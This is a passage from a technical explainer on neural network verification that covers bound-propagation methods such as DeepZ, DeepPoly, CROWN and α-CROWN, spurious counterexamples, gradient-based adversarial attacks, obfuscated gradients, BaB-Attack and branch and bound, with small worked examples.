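AI2 also used zonotopes, but it handled the ReLU with a general-purpose operation for joining shapes, which Singh and colleagues found slower and less precise than DeepZ's method. In DeepZ, the time to process a ReLU is proportional to the number of noise symbols. Larger boxes take longer because they make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol. If most neurons are unstable, the total work grows roughly as n²·N³. On digit classifiers with 34,688 hidden neurons, the average time rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 17 seconds at ε = 0.3, and the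 share of robustness properties that DeepZ proved fell from 97% to 37%.

### The triangle relaxation

The next methods enclose each unstable ReLU between straight lines. For an input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output h satisfies

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

h ≥ αz, for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above that line. The lower line, αz, never rises above the graph, because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive, and those are the ReLU's outputs in the two cases.

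Setting α to 0 gives h ≥ 0, and setting it to 1 gives h ≥ z. These two bounds and the upper line enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u.

The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the upper line exceeds the neuron's true output by −ul/(u − l). This error is 1 for a range of −2 to 2. The triangle's area is −ul/2, so narrowing the range to −1 to 2 cuts the area from 2 to 1. Narrowing it to 0 to 2 makes the neuron stable and removes the error. All line-based methods therefore depend heavily on tight limits for the neurons in earlier layers.

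### Linear bounds carried backwards

DeepPoly and CROWN are closely related methods that keep the upper line and one lower line for each unstable ReLU. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN.

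Both methods work from the output back to the input:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output by one of its lines. For a lower bound on the margin, an output with a positive weight gets its lower line and an output with a negative weight gets its upper line.
3. Replace each ReLU's input by its formula in terms of the previous layer, and collect the terms.
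4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true margin in the box. We can find its minimum there without a search by setting each input to its lowest allowed value if its coefficient is positive and to its highest if the coefficient is negative.

In the small network, h1 and h2 both have weight −1 in the margin, so both get the upper line, which is 0.5·z + 1:

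h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel because the method keeps the neurons as formulas in the inputs until the final step. The margin is then at least c − 3, which proves the property only for c above 3. With c = 2.5, the lower bound is −0.5 and the method returns "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.5.

Singh and colleagues use the same two neurons as the first layer of their worked example and get the same limits of 4 and 3. Their example continues through a second hidden layer to two output scores, p + q + 1 and q. Bounding the scores separately gives 1 to 5.5 for the first and 0 to 2 for the second, so the first minus the second could be as low as −1. Tracing this difference back through the network cancels q and leaves p + 1, which lies between 1 and 4, so the first score is always higher. This is why verifiers bound the difference between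 scores instead of comparing their ranges.

DeepPoly and CROWN lose precision by keeping only one of the two lower lines that bound each ReLU. If they kept both, a sum of p ReLU outputs with positive weights would have 2^p possible lower bounds, one for each way of choosing the lines. They set the slope α of the line they keep to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the upper and lower lines. For an input range of −1 to 3, they choose α = 1, which gives an area of 2, compared with 3 for DeepZ's band and 1.5 for the full triangle.

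This choice makes a large difference in practice. On a digit classifier with 1,810 hidden neurons at ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of the robustness properties and DeepZ proved 46%. On one with 4,106 hidden neurons, DeepPoly proved 79% and DeepZ proved 58%. DeepPoly was also up to four times as fast.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues measured precision by searching for the largest ε at which the proof still succeeds. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN raised the average from 0.00134, achieved by the earlier Fast-Lin method, to 0.00169, a gain of 26%. Both values are smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel, which is about 0.0039 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a box of either size around a stored image contains no other stored image.

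Both methods need much more computation than a single run of the network. Before they can bound a ReLU with lines, they need limits on its input, which they find by carrying bounds back from that neuron too. For n layers of N neurons, the computation grows as n²·N³, so doubling the depth multiplies it by four and doubling the width by eight.

Substituting bounds back through the layers of a large network can take a very long time without the right hardware. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly needed around 41 hours on an ordinary processor to verify one image on an 18-layer residual network. A variant that summarises blocks of layers and carries the bounds back only four steps at a time averaged about 54 minutes. The verifier can stop at any layer and insert that layer's known bounds instead of substituting further. This is always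 sound but generally gives looser bounds.

### The linear program and α-CROWN

A verifier can use a linear programming solver to compute the smallest margin that all the triangles allow, instead of choosing one lower line. In the small network, the lower bound is still c − 3, because x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfy every inequality. Only the upper lines matter for this margin, and DeepPoly already uses them.

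The lower lines matter when the margin contains neurons with positive weights. Suppose the margin were h1 + h2 − x1 + d for some constant d. (Networks with skip connections can pass an input directly to a later layer.) On each of the four activation patterns, h1 + h2 − x1 is at least 0, and it is exactly 0 at the origin, so the property is true for every d above 0. With the same α for both neurons, the lower lines give

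h1 + h2 − x1 ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) − x1 = (2α − 1)·x1

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the box is −|2α − 1|. This is −1 if α is 0 or 1, the only values that DeepPoly and CROWN consider. If α is 0.5, it is 0, which is exact.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, turned this into a method, now known as α-CROWN, that adjusts α separately for each unstable neuron. It computes how the final lower bound would change with each α, moves every α a little in the direction that raises the bound, brings any that have left the range from 0 to 1 back into it, and repeats. In the example above, starting from 0, moving both values to 0.1 raises the bound from −1 to −0.8. The bound is valid at every step, so the verifier can stop at any time, and a poor search only makes the bound looser.

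For fixed limits l and u, the best choice of α gives the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues say that tuning α on a GPU can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving the linear program. Li and colleagues explain that linear programming solvers typically run on CPUs and cannot keep up with bound propagation on GPUs when there are thousands of sub-problems.

α-CROWN can even produce a better bound than the linear program. The linear program uses limits l and u that are fixed in advance for every triangle. In α-CROWN, those limits depend on the α values of earlier layers, so tuning can tighten them and shrink the triangles in later layers. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, the linear program's bounds were much better than α-CROWN's before tuning, but tuning soon made α-CROWN's better. When they rebuilt the linear program with the tighter limits, its bounds were again slightly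 better than α-CROWN's.

The table compares the methods on the two margins.

| Method | Proves c − h1 − h2 > 0 for | Proves h1 + h2 − x1 + d > 0 for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | c > 4 | d > 1 |
| Zonotopes, as in DeepZ | c > 3 | d > 0 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | c > 3 | d > 1 |
| α-CROWN | c > 3 | d > 0 |
| Linear program over the triangles | c > 3 | d > 0 |
| Exact answer | c > 2 | d > 0 |

The ranking of these methods by precision usually holds, but not always. DeepPoly proved more than DeepZ in the benchmarks of Singh and colleagues, but DeepZ does better on the second margin because the lower edge of its band happens to have slope 0.5.

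Nothing in the table closes the gap between 3 and 2 on the first margin. The upper line is already as low as it can be for a single neuron, and it has no α to tune. A tighter bound requires either a relaxation that covers both neurons together or splitting the problem into cases.

### Beyond the reach of exact solvers

The exact methods described earlier rely on the ReLU's two linear pieces. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth, so a network that uses them has no finite list of activation patterns to check. Over-approximation needs only a line above the curve and a line below it. For these lines, CROWN uses tangents and lines between points on the curve, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that it takes only about 20% longer on these networks than on ReLU networks.

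The quality of the linear bounds matters even more for tanh neurons than for ReLUs. On a digit classifier with 3,010 tanh neurons at ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% of the robustness properties, while DeepZ proved 1%.

Current tools cover many more kinds of layer. According to Ladner and colleagues, the bound-propagation library in α,β-CROWN supports recurrent networks, transformers, trigonometric functions and pooling. α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026. It also splits cases that the bounds leave undecided, so it does not rely on over-approximation alone.

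Over-approximation can also handle sets of inputs that are not boxes. To verify robustness to rotation, Singh and colleagues computed the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the image rotated through a range of angles. These values define a box that contains every rotated image. The box was too loose for a wide range of angles, so they divided the range into small parts and ran DeepPoly on each. They describe this as the first proof of robustness to rotations in which each new pixel value is a blend of neighbouring ones.

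The strongest claim for over-approximation is that it can handle larger networks. Müller and colleagues state that exact verifiers do not scale to the networks in their study. GPUPoly does so by exploiting the structure of convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. Most of the numbers in the large matrices that DeepPoly multiplies are therefore zero, and GPUPoly skips them. Standard software libraries, which don't skip the zeros, ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons.

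However, the largest networks in these experiments were favourable cases. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* tested residual networks of 18 and 34 layers from the GPUPoly study, and notes that they were trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify. DeepZ's best result was also on a network trained with DiffAI, a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, where it proved 97% of properties in an average of 133 seconds. Even with this training, DeepZ proved only 50% of the properties of a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, at an ε of just 0.006. DeepZ returns "unknown" both for real violations and for properties it is too imprecise to prove, so the other half may include both.

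## How over-approximation produces false adversarial examples

With c = 2.5, the small network's margin never falls below 0.5, but DeepPoly and CROWN give a lower bound of −0.5. The abstraction therefore contains margins that the network cannot produce. If a verifier reports the input from the point with the lowest abstract margin as adversarial, it produces a false adversarial example.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that all abstraction-based methods are imprecise, so choosing a different abstraction doesn't remove the problem. In *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) trace the imprecision to two main sources: the analysis discards information about how neurons depend on each other, and the lines that bound an activation function don't fit it exactly. Either source can cause a false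 alarm on its own.

### Forgotten dependencies between neurons

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which forgotten dependencies are the only cause of over-approximation. A toy network computes an aircraft's steering angle from the distance x to another aircraft (between 4 and 6) and the angle of approach y (between 1 and 5). One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Both neurons are always active, so the output is exactly x + 2y, which never exceeds 16.

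The steering angle must not exceed 20. Interval analysis finds that the first neuron can reach 27 and that the second can be as low as 5, so it gives an upper limit of 22 and cannot prove the property. But the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second drops to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1, so no input produces an output of 22.

If the analysis represents each neuron as a formula in the inputs, it gets the exact range in this example, 6 to 16. In deeper networks, an analysis that works forward from the inputs can still lose dependencies. Suppose one path through the later layers adds h1 to the output and another subtracts it, so that the two contributions cancel in the real network. The analysis may use the upper line for h1 on the first path and the lower line on the second, and in the small network the difference could then be as large as 2.

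DeepPoly and CROWN avoid this particular error by carrying the bounds backwards, which takes more computation. Kern and colleagues reduce it in a forward analysis by treating some neurons as new variables, so that both paths refer to the same unknown, which then cancels. They tested this on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 60 seconds each, using a verifier that also divides the box into smaller boxes. The verifier left 11 questions undecided without the new variables and 2 with them.

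### The gap between a ReLU and its line

An example from Yang and colleagues isolates the other cause. On the same box as the small network, their margin is

m = x1 + x2 + 2.5 − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The network has a second ReLU, but it is always active, so only one neuron needs a relaxation. The smallest real margin is 0.5, but DeepPoly's lower bound is −0.5. That bound occurs at (−1, −1), where the unstable ReLU's input is 0. The neuron outputs 0 there, but the relaxation's upper line is at 1, which accounts for the whole difference between the real margin and the bound.

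For a network with one hidden layer, the abstract margin at any input is the real margin minus the sum of each hidden neuron's gap times the absolute value of its weight. At the centre of the small network's box, both neurons have a gap of 1, so the abstract margin is 0.5 instead of 2.5. It is still positive, so there is no false adversarial example at that point. Along the edge x1 = 1, the two gaps add up to only 1, but the real margin is 0.5, so the abstract margin is negative.

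A neuron with a wide input range is not necessarily the one responsible for a false alarm. Li and colleagues compare two neurons with the same weight, one whose input ranges from −2 to 18 and one whose input ranges from −4 to 4. At the input that causes the false alarm, the first neuron receives 8 and has a gap of 1, while the second receives 0 and has a gap of 2, so the second contributes twice as much to the error despite its narrower range.

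### Growth with depth and with ε

Errors from one layer enter the next, where they can grow, even in a network without ReLUs. For example, suppose each layer replaces two numbers, a and b, with their sum and their difference. Two layers double the original numbers, since (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a and (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. If the original numbers lie between −1 and 1, each number lies between −32 and 32 after ten layers. Interval analysis misses the cancellation and doubles the limits at every layer, so it gives −1,024 to 1,024, which is 32 times too wide.

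Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that in networks with random initial weights and no activation functions, the ratio of the true range to the interval range shrinks exponentially with depth. They found that their results also predict the behaviour of ReLU networks. Training with interval bounds can reverse much of this effect, producing networks with almost exact intervals but somewhat lower accuracy. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, likewise concludes that the precision of linear bounds can depend heavily on the trained network, so depth alone is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect.

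A larger ε increases the error because it widens the input ranges of unstable neurons and makes more neurons unstable. In the small network, a box of radius ε around (0, 0) gives each ReLU an input range of −2ε to 2ε. The true minimum margin is c − 2ε, and the bound from DeepPoly or CROWN is c − 3ε. With c = 2.5, the network is robust for every ε below 1.25, but these methods can prove it only for ε below about 0.83, so they produce false alarms for the values in between.

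The bounds are exact for small boxes around (0.5, 0.25). The ReLU inputs at that point are 0.75 and 0.25, and each can move by up to 2ε, so neither can change sign until ε exceeds 0.125. At ε = 0.25, the second ReLU's input ranges from −0.25 to 0.75, and its upper line exceeds the ReLU's true output by as much as 0.1875.

The same effect helps the verifier when it shrinks the box. Wang and colleagues analyse the steering network separately for approach angles from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. This lowers the upper limit from 22 to 20, which is enough to prove the property even with plain intervals.

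### Extracting a candidate input

A failed proof doesn't always come with an input to test. In the steering example, the output of 22 would need x to be 6 and 4 at once, so no input produces it. There are two common ways to get a candidate input from a verifier that uses linear constraints.

One way to find a candidate adversarial input is to solve the linear program that minimises the margin. The solution assigns a value to every input and every neuron, and the verifier keeps the input values as the candidate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a design that runs the network on this candidate and, if it is not adversarial, lists the neurons whose values in the solution do not match a real ReLU. Other parts of the verifier can then use the list to decide where to be more precise.

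The other way needs no solver. Bound propagation computes a linear lower bound on the margin, w·x + b, and already finds the point in the box where this bound is lowest. It sets each input to its lower limit if the input's weight is positive and to its upper limit if the weight is negative. Li and colleagues use this point as the candidate, and take the lower limit where a weight is zero.

In the small network with c = 2.5, the lower bound is 0.5 − x1. The weight of x1 is −1, so x1 takes its upper limit, 1. The weight of x2 is 0, so any value of x2 gives the same bound, and x2 takes its lower limit, −1. The candidate is (1, −1), and its abstract margin is −0.5.

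In the real network, the first ReLU receives 1 − 1 = 0 and outputs 0, and the second receives 1 + 1 = 2 and outputs 2. The real margin is 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5, so the candidate is spurious. The upper lines give 1 for the first neuron and 2 for the second, so all of the error at this point comes from the first neuron.

Changing c moves the abstract and real margins by the same amount and leaves the candidate where it is.

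| c | Lower bound | Lowest abstract margin | Real margin at (1, −1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.5 − x1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | The bound proves the property |
| 2.5 | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | The candidate is spurious |
| 1.9 | −0.1 − x1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | The candidate is a real counterexample |

A linear programming solver could return a different candidate, because several points share the lowest abstract margin. One solution is x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h1 = h2 = 1.5, where both neurons are 0.5 above their real outputs. In the solution at (1, −1), only the first neuron is wrong, and it is off by 1. The list of mismatched neurons therefore depends on which solution the solver returns.

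The method based on weights adds almost no computation, because the verifier already needs w to compute the bound. Kern and colleagues compared it with testing the centre of each box, again on ACAS Xu. Both methods found all 45 violations, but the weights method took a total of 12.82 seconds on these, compared with 25.78 seconds for testing the centre. The difference is larger in the small network, where the centre is a counterexample only if c is 0 or less, whereas (1, −1) is one whenever the property is false.

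### What the check settles

The candidate is always an allowed input because every coordinate is within its limits. Only the output that the abstraction assigns to it may be wrong, and running the real network on it once is enough to check that output.

If the real margin is zero or negative, the property is false and the verifier can stop, even if the abstraction's values were inaccurate. (This assumes that rounding does not change the margin's sign.) With c = 1.9, the abstraction's value for the first neuron is still off by 1 and its margin at (1, −1) is −1.1, but the real margin is −0.1, so the input is adversarial.

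If the real margin is positive, the check has cleared that one input and says nothing about the rest of the box. Consider a network with a single ReLU and the margin

m = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.75·x2.

On the usual box, the upper line gives the lower bound −0.5·x1 + 0.25·x2. This bound is lowest at (1, −1), where the abstract margin is −0.75 and the real margin is 0.25. That point is a spurious candidate, but the network is still not robust, because the real margin at (1, 1) is −0.25.

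The same thing happens in a worked example by Zhang and colleagues, in which a network with two inputs must keep its output at −2.5 or above. The first analysis gives a lower bound 2.1 below that limit, along with a spurious counterexample. After the verifier divides the problem into cases, it finds a real counterexample in one of them.

A harmless candidate narrows the range for the true minimum margin, which must lie between the abstract lower bound and the candidate's real margin. In the small network with c = 2.5, that range is −0.5 to 0.5. Because the range includes zero, it doesn't settle whether the box contains an adversarial input. The candidate happens to have the lowest real margin in the box, but the check doesn't establish this.

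Even a very low abstract margin does not remove the need to check whether a violation is real. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that the error of layer-by-layer relaxations can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed threshold separates real violations from spurious ones on every network.

For some properties, checking a candidate counterexample requires running the network more than once. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, study global robustness, which requires that any two sufficiently similar inputs in a region produce similar outputs. A candidate counterexample to this property is a pair of inputs, so checking it means running the network on both and comparing the outputs.

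### "Unknown" or an unchecked candidate

The user bears the cost of an "unknown" verdict, and must either pay for a slower, more precise analysis or do without an answer.

If a tool reports an unchecked candidate as a violation, a developer may look for a fault that doesn't exist, or may retrain or reject a network that satisfies the property. Whoever receives the report can prevent this by running the candidate through the network, but only if they have access to the network and know that the tool hasn't already done so. It is much better for the tool to run this check, which takes less computation than even interval bounds. A tool that computes only a range of possible margins has no candidate to run, and should return "unknown".

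VNN-COMP heavily penalises tools for wrong verdicts, including false alarms. It also has a standard format for counterexamples so that the organisers can check them automatically. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 437 results from one tool, SobolBox, as incorrect or missing a counterexample. That category combines different failures, so the figure does not show how many were false alarms.

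## The case for searching by attack

An attack cannot produce a spurious counterexample, because it searches the real network instead of an abstraction. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) call it trivial to check whether an attack has worked. Someone who wants adversarial inputs and doesn't need a proof that none exist can skip verification.

Attacks also scale well, and in practice they can be run on any network small enough to train. An attack only has to run the network and, in most cases, compute its gradient, which gives how fast the output changes with each input value. The work per step grows in proportion to the network's depth, while DeepPoly's work grows with the square of the depth.

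Attacks can also be very fast on small networks. Das and Mohalik searched for violations of the ACAS Xu properties by sampling, without using gradients. Their program found most of the violations orders of magnitude faster than the verifiers nnenum and Neurify. On several networks, it needed 100 samples or fewer and about 0.02 seconds.

### Projected gradient descent

Many attacks are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that it is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It works as follows:

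1. Pick a random starting point x in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at x.
3. Move each input value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the margin. Leave it where it is if its slope is zero.
4. If a value has left the box, set it to the nearest limit. This is the projection.
5. Run the network. Stop if the margin is zero or less, and otherwise return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update rule

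x_new = P(x − α·sign(∇m(x))),

where ∇m(x) is the gradient, "sign" turns each slope into −1, 0 or 1, and P is the projection. After a set number of steps, the attack restarts from another random point. (Mądry and colleagues raise the network's loss, a measure of its error, instead of lowering the margin.)

The table shows two runs with α = 0.5 on the network with margin m = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.75·x2, for which bound propagation gave a spurious candidate.

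| Steps taken | First run | Margin | Second run | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.775 | (−0.4, 0.1) | 1.075 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.15 | (−0.4, −0.4) | 0.7 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | −0.25 | (−0.4, −0.9) | 0.325 |
| 3 | | | (−0.4, −1) | 0.25 |

The first run finds a counterexample. In the second run the ReLU is inactive, so changing x1 slightly makes no difference and the attack only lowers x2. It ends at a margin of 0.25, and no nearby point has a lower margin. The same happens from every start with x1 + x2 below zero, which is half the box. Restarts solve the problem here, since twenty random starts would all fail only about once in a million attempts.

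Real networks have far more inputs, so Mądry and colleagues tested whether restarts are enough there too. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but with similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues take this as evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely find points with a much higher loss, but they concede that isolated ones may exist. If the starts that lead to a counterexample fill a billionth of the box, 100,000 restarts will miss it 99.99% of the time.

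### What a failed attack leaves open

Das and Mohalik ran their search 100 times on each network. On one network, 96 runs found a violation, but someone who saw only one of the other four might have wrongly believed that the property held.

An attack may also fail because of its code. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. Many implementations also return the last input they tried, even if an earlier one was better.

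A more serious problem is that a defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial inputs. Suppose a defence rounds each input value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network in the table. The counterexample (1, 1) still works, because rounding does not change it. But a tiny change to an input almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. The network then looks robust unless a random starting point is already adversarial.

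Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on misleading gradients. New attacks, which kept to the original papers' limits on how much an input could be changed, broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The accuracy of six of these defences, used alone, fell to between 0% and 9%.

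The new attacks dealt with three causes. If a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attack runs that step normally but computes the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged. In the rounding example, PGD can then again go from (0.2, 0.1) to (1, 1) in two steps. If a defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence involves a long chain of computations, which can make gradients vanish or explode, the attack searches over different variables that avoid the chain.

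Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs. Random sampling should not find adversarial inputs that a gradient-based attack misses. An attack with no limit on the size of the change can replace the whole image, so it should always succeed, and a failure means the attack is flawed.

The two defences without misleading gradients both used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial inputs. Mądry and colleagues developed one of them and had reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues list it at 47%, so an attack-based estimate can stay nearly the same under a second evaluation.

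### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that researchers have broken. Many of these breaks required someone to study the defence and adapt the attack to it. In the conference version of the same paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest ensemble of AI agents broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises.

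Diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean an image before classification, is a recent example. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations that put these defences' accuracy under attack at about 46%, and notes that earlier estimates were too high. *TARO* (2026) explains that when the cleaning is itself an optimisation, a correct attack must compute gradients through the whole process, including terms that the software drops by default.

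Some defences do survive adapted attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One defence's accuracy collapsed under adapted attacks, but two that produce more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. This is good evidence that those two are robust, but nobody has proved that a better attack would fail.

Gradients can be misleading even when nobody has added a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard attacks failed on the three convolutional networks, and some images seemed robust even to unlimited changes. This happened because numerical problems in the computation meant the software returned gradients of zero.

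This can happen because the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. With two classes and a margin of 110, that probability is about 10^−48, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the margin does not contain this factor. Mahmood and colleagues solved their problem with a loss based on the difference between the two scores.

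The usual safeguard is to run several different attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack, an ensemble of four, as a widely accepted standard. However, the review *Auto-ART* (2026) finds that no single procedure yet deals with misleading gradients in every setting.

### SobolBox and the unproved "holds"

A careful attack returns "unknown" when it finds nothing. SobolBox, written by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, sometimes returns "holds" instead. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first spreads sample points evenly over the box and checks them for violations. If it finds none, it starts from the samples with the most extreme outputs and uses optimisation to look for more extreme ones. It then treats the lowest and highest values found as the limits of the network's outputs. If no violation fits within these limits, it returns "holds".

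These limits are under-approximations, since the network's true range may extend beyond them. The tool's own description therefore calls its "holds" verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". In a separate mode for networks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox never returns "holds".

This error is the opposite of a spurious counterexample. For the network in the table above, the true minimum margin is −0.25. Bound propagation gives −0.75, which is too low, and proposes an input that is harmless. A search that ended like the second run would give 0.25, which is too high, and would miss the real counterexample. Running the network on the proposed input reveals the first error, but the failed search would leave no such input to check.

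*BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025), an earlier tool by the same author, shows that this can happen in practice. It took 20 samples per input, or 100 for a five-input ACAS Xu network, and then ran an optimiser. It answered 35 of 50 questions in a little over five minutes. Three of its "holds" verdicts concern the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues had tested that property on 36 networks, including two of the three that received these verdicts, and Reluplex found violations in 35. At least one of the three verdicts therefore appears to be wrong.

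### Using case splitting to attack

For some images, attacks find no adversarial input and verifiers fail to prove that none exists. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack for these images. BaB-Attack searches through activation patterns instead of inputs, using the case splitting of the α,β-CROWN verifier.

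BaB-Attack divides the problem into cases by fixing some of the ReLUs as active or inactive, and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the margin in each. It drops any case with a positive bound, because that case contains no adversarial input. Verifiers typically split the case with the lowest bound next, which tends to produce many cases with few ReLUs fixed. BaB-Attack instead keeps a limited number of cases, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and splits them further, so it quickly reaches cases with many ReLUs fixed. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising of these.

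A second search starts from near misses, which are inputs with a small but positive margin, many of them found by PGD. It takes the activation pattern of one near miss, frees the ReLUs whose states vary most across the near misses, and keeps the others fixed. The solver then looks for the lowest margin. BaB-Attack does not return to the cases it skipped, so it is incomplete.

The main test used six networks trained on adversarial inputs. Zhang and colleagues took the test images that each network classified correctly and ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They then removed the images on which an attack succeeded and those that α,β-CROWN could prove robust. The table shows how many of the remaining images three other methods attacked successfully. Square, which uses random search, did best among the six additional attacks that search the input space.

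| Network | Remaining images | Square | Mixed-integer solver alone | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, A | 47 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Digits, B | 616 | 3 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, C | 151 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, D | 265 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, E | 914 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, F | 1,207 | 0 | 9 | 26 |
| Total | 3,200 | 7 | 56 | 88 |

BaB-Attack's 88 successes prove that PGD can miss adversarial inputs even after hundreds of restarts. But the ordinary attacks had already succeeded on 13,430 images, so BaB-Attack added less than 1%. This supports the case for simple attacks, although 3,112 images remain undecided. If all of those have adversarial inputs, the ordinary attacks failed on nearly one in five of the images that have them.

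BaB-Attack also depends heavily on ordinary attacks. On network B, the search guided by the verifier's bounds found only 6 adversarial inputs by itself. Adding the search around near misses raised the count to 31, and the full method found 32.

When BaB-Attack succeeded, it took between 36 and 167 seconds on average, depending on the network, while the mixed-integer solver took between 66 and 2,210. Gradient-based attacks often take a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues intend BaB-Attack for networks that verifiers can handle, not for large vision models, so it lacks the main advantage of attacks, which is that they scale to large networks. Zhang says in the slides for a conference talk, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, that BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN.

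### Why verifiers attack first

If a property is false, no proof of it exists, so over-approximation alone will return "unknown". A complete verifier may split many cases before it finds a counterexample. A quick attack can often find one in seconds, and a failed attack adds only those seconds to the running time. If an attack takes 1 second and saves 100 seconds whenever it succeeds, running it first saves time overall as long as it succeeds on more than one question in 100.

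Several tools in VNN-COMP 2026 work this way. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, runs PGD first, then CROWN and then α-CROWN. NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs before it computes reachable sets. Agate runs an attack and a complete search in parallel.

A verifier can keep attacking after the proof search begins. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a verifier that runs 40 steps of PGD before it splits any cases. While splitting, it runs further attacks and also tests the inputs where the abstraction's lower bound is lowest.

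An initial attack saves little time if someone has already removed the easy counterexamples. For a vision transformer benchmark described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the α,β-CROWN team excluded every image on which PGD succeeded within 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. A short run of PGD on the remaining images is unlikely to find a counterexample.

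## The case for combining bounds with case splitting

Branch and bound starts with a relaxation that is quick to compute, like any verifier based on over-approximation. If the resulting bound on the margin is not positive, it divides the problem into cases and bounds each one, then further divides only the cases whose bounds are still not positive.

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases only when the relaxation fails to prove the property, so it spends extra time only on problems for which a verifier without case splitting would return "unknown".

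In the small network, the first bound proves the property when c is above 3, and the candidate (1, −1) refutes it when c is 2 or less. The verifier has to split only when c is above 2 and at most 3. Bunel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in tests on 27 small networks, where properties that held or failed by a wide margin were easy to decide and those that held or failed narrowly were much harder.

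### The algorithm and why it stops

Branch and bound is a general optimisation method from 1960. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) adapted it to neural networks, and Bunel and colleagues developed it further. For a yes-or-no question it works as follows:

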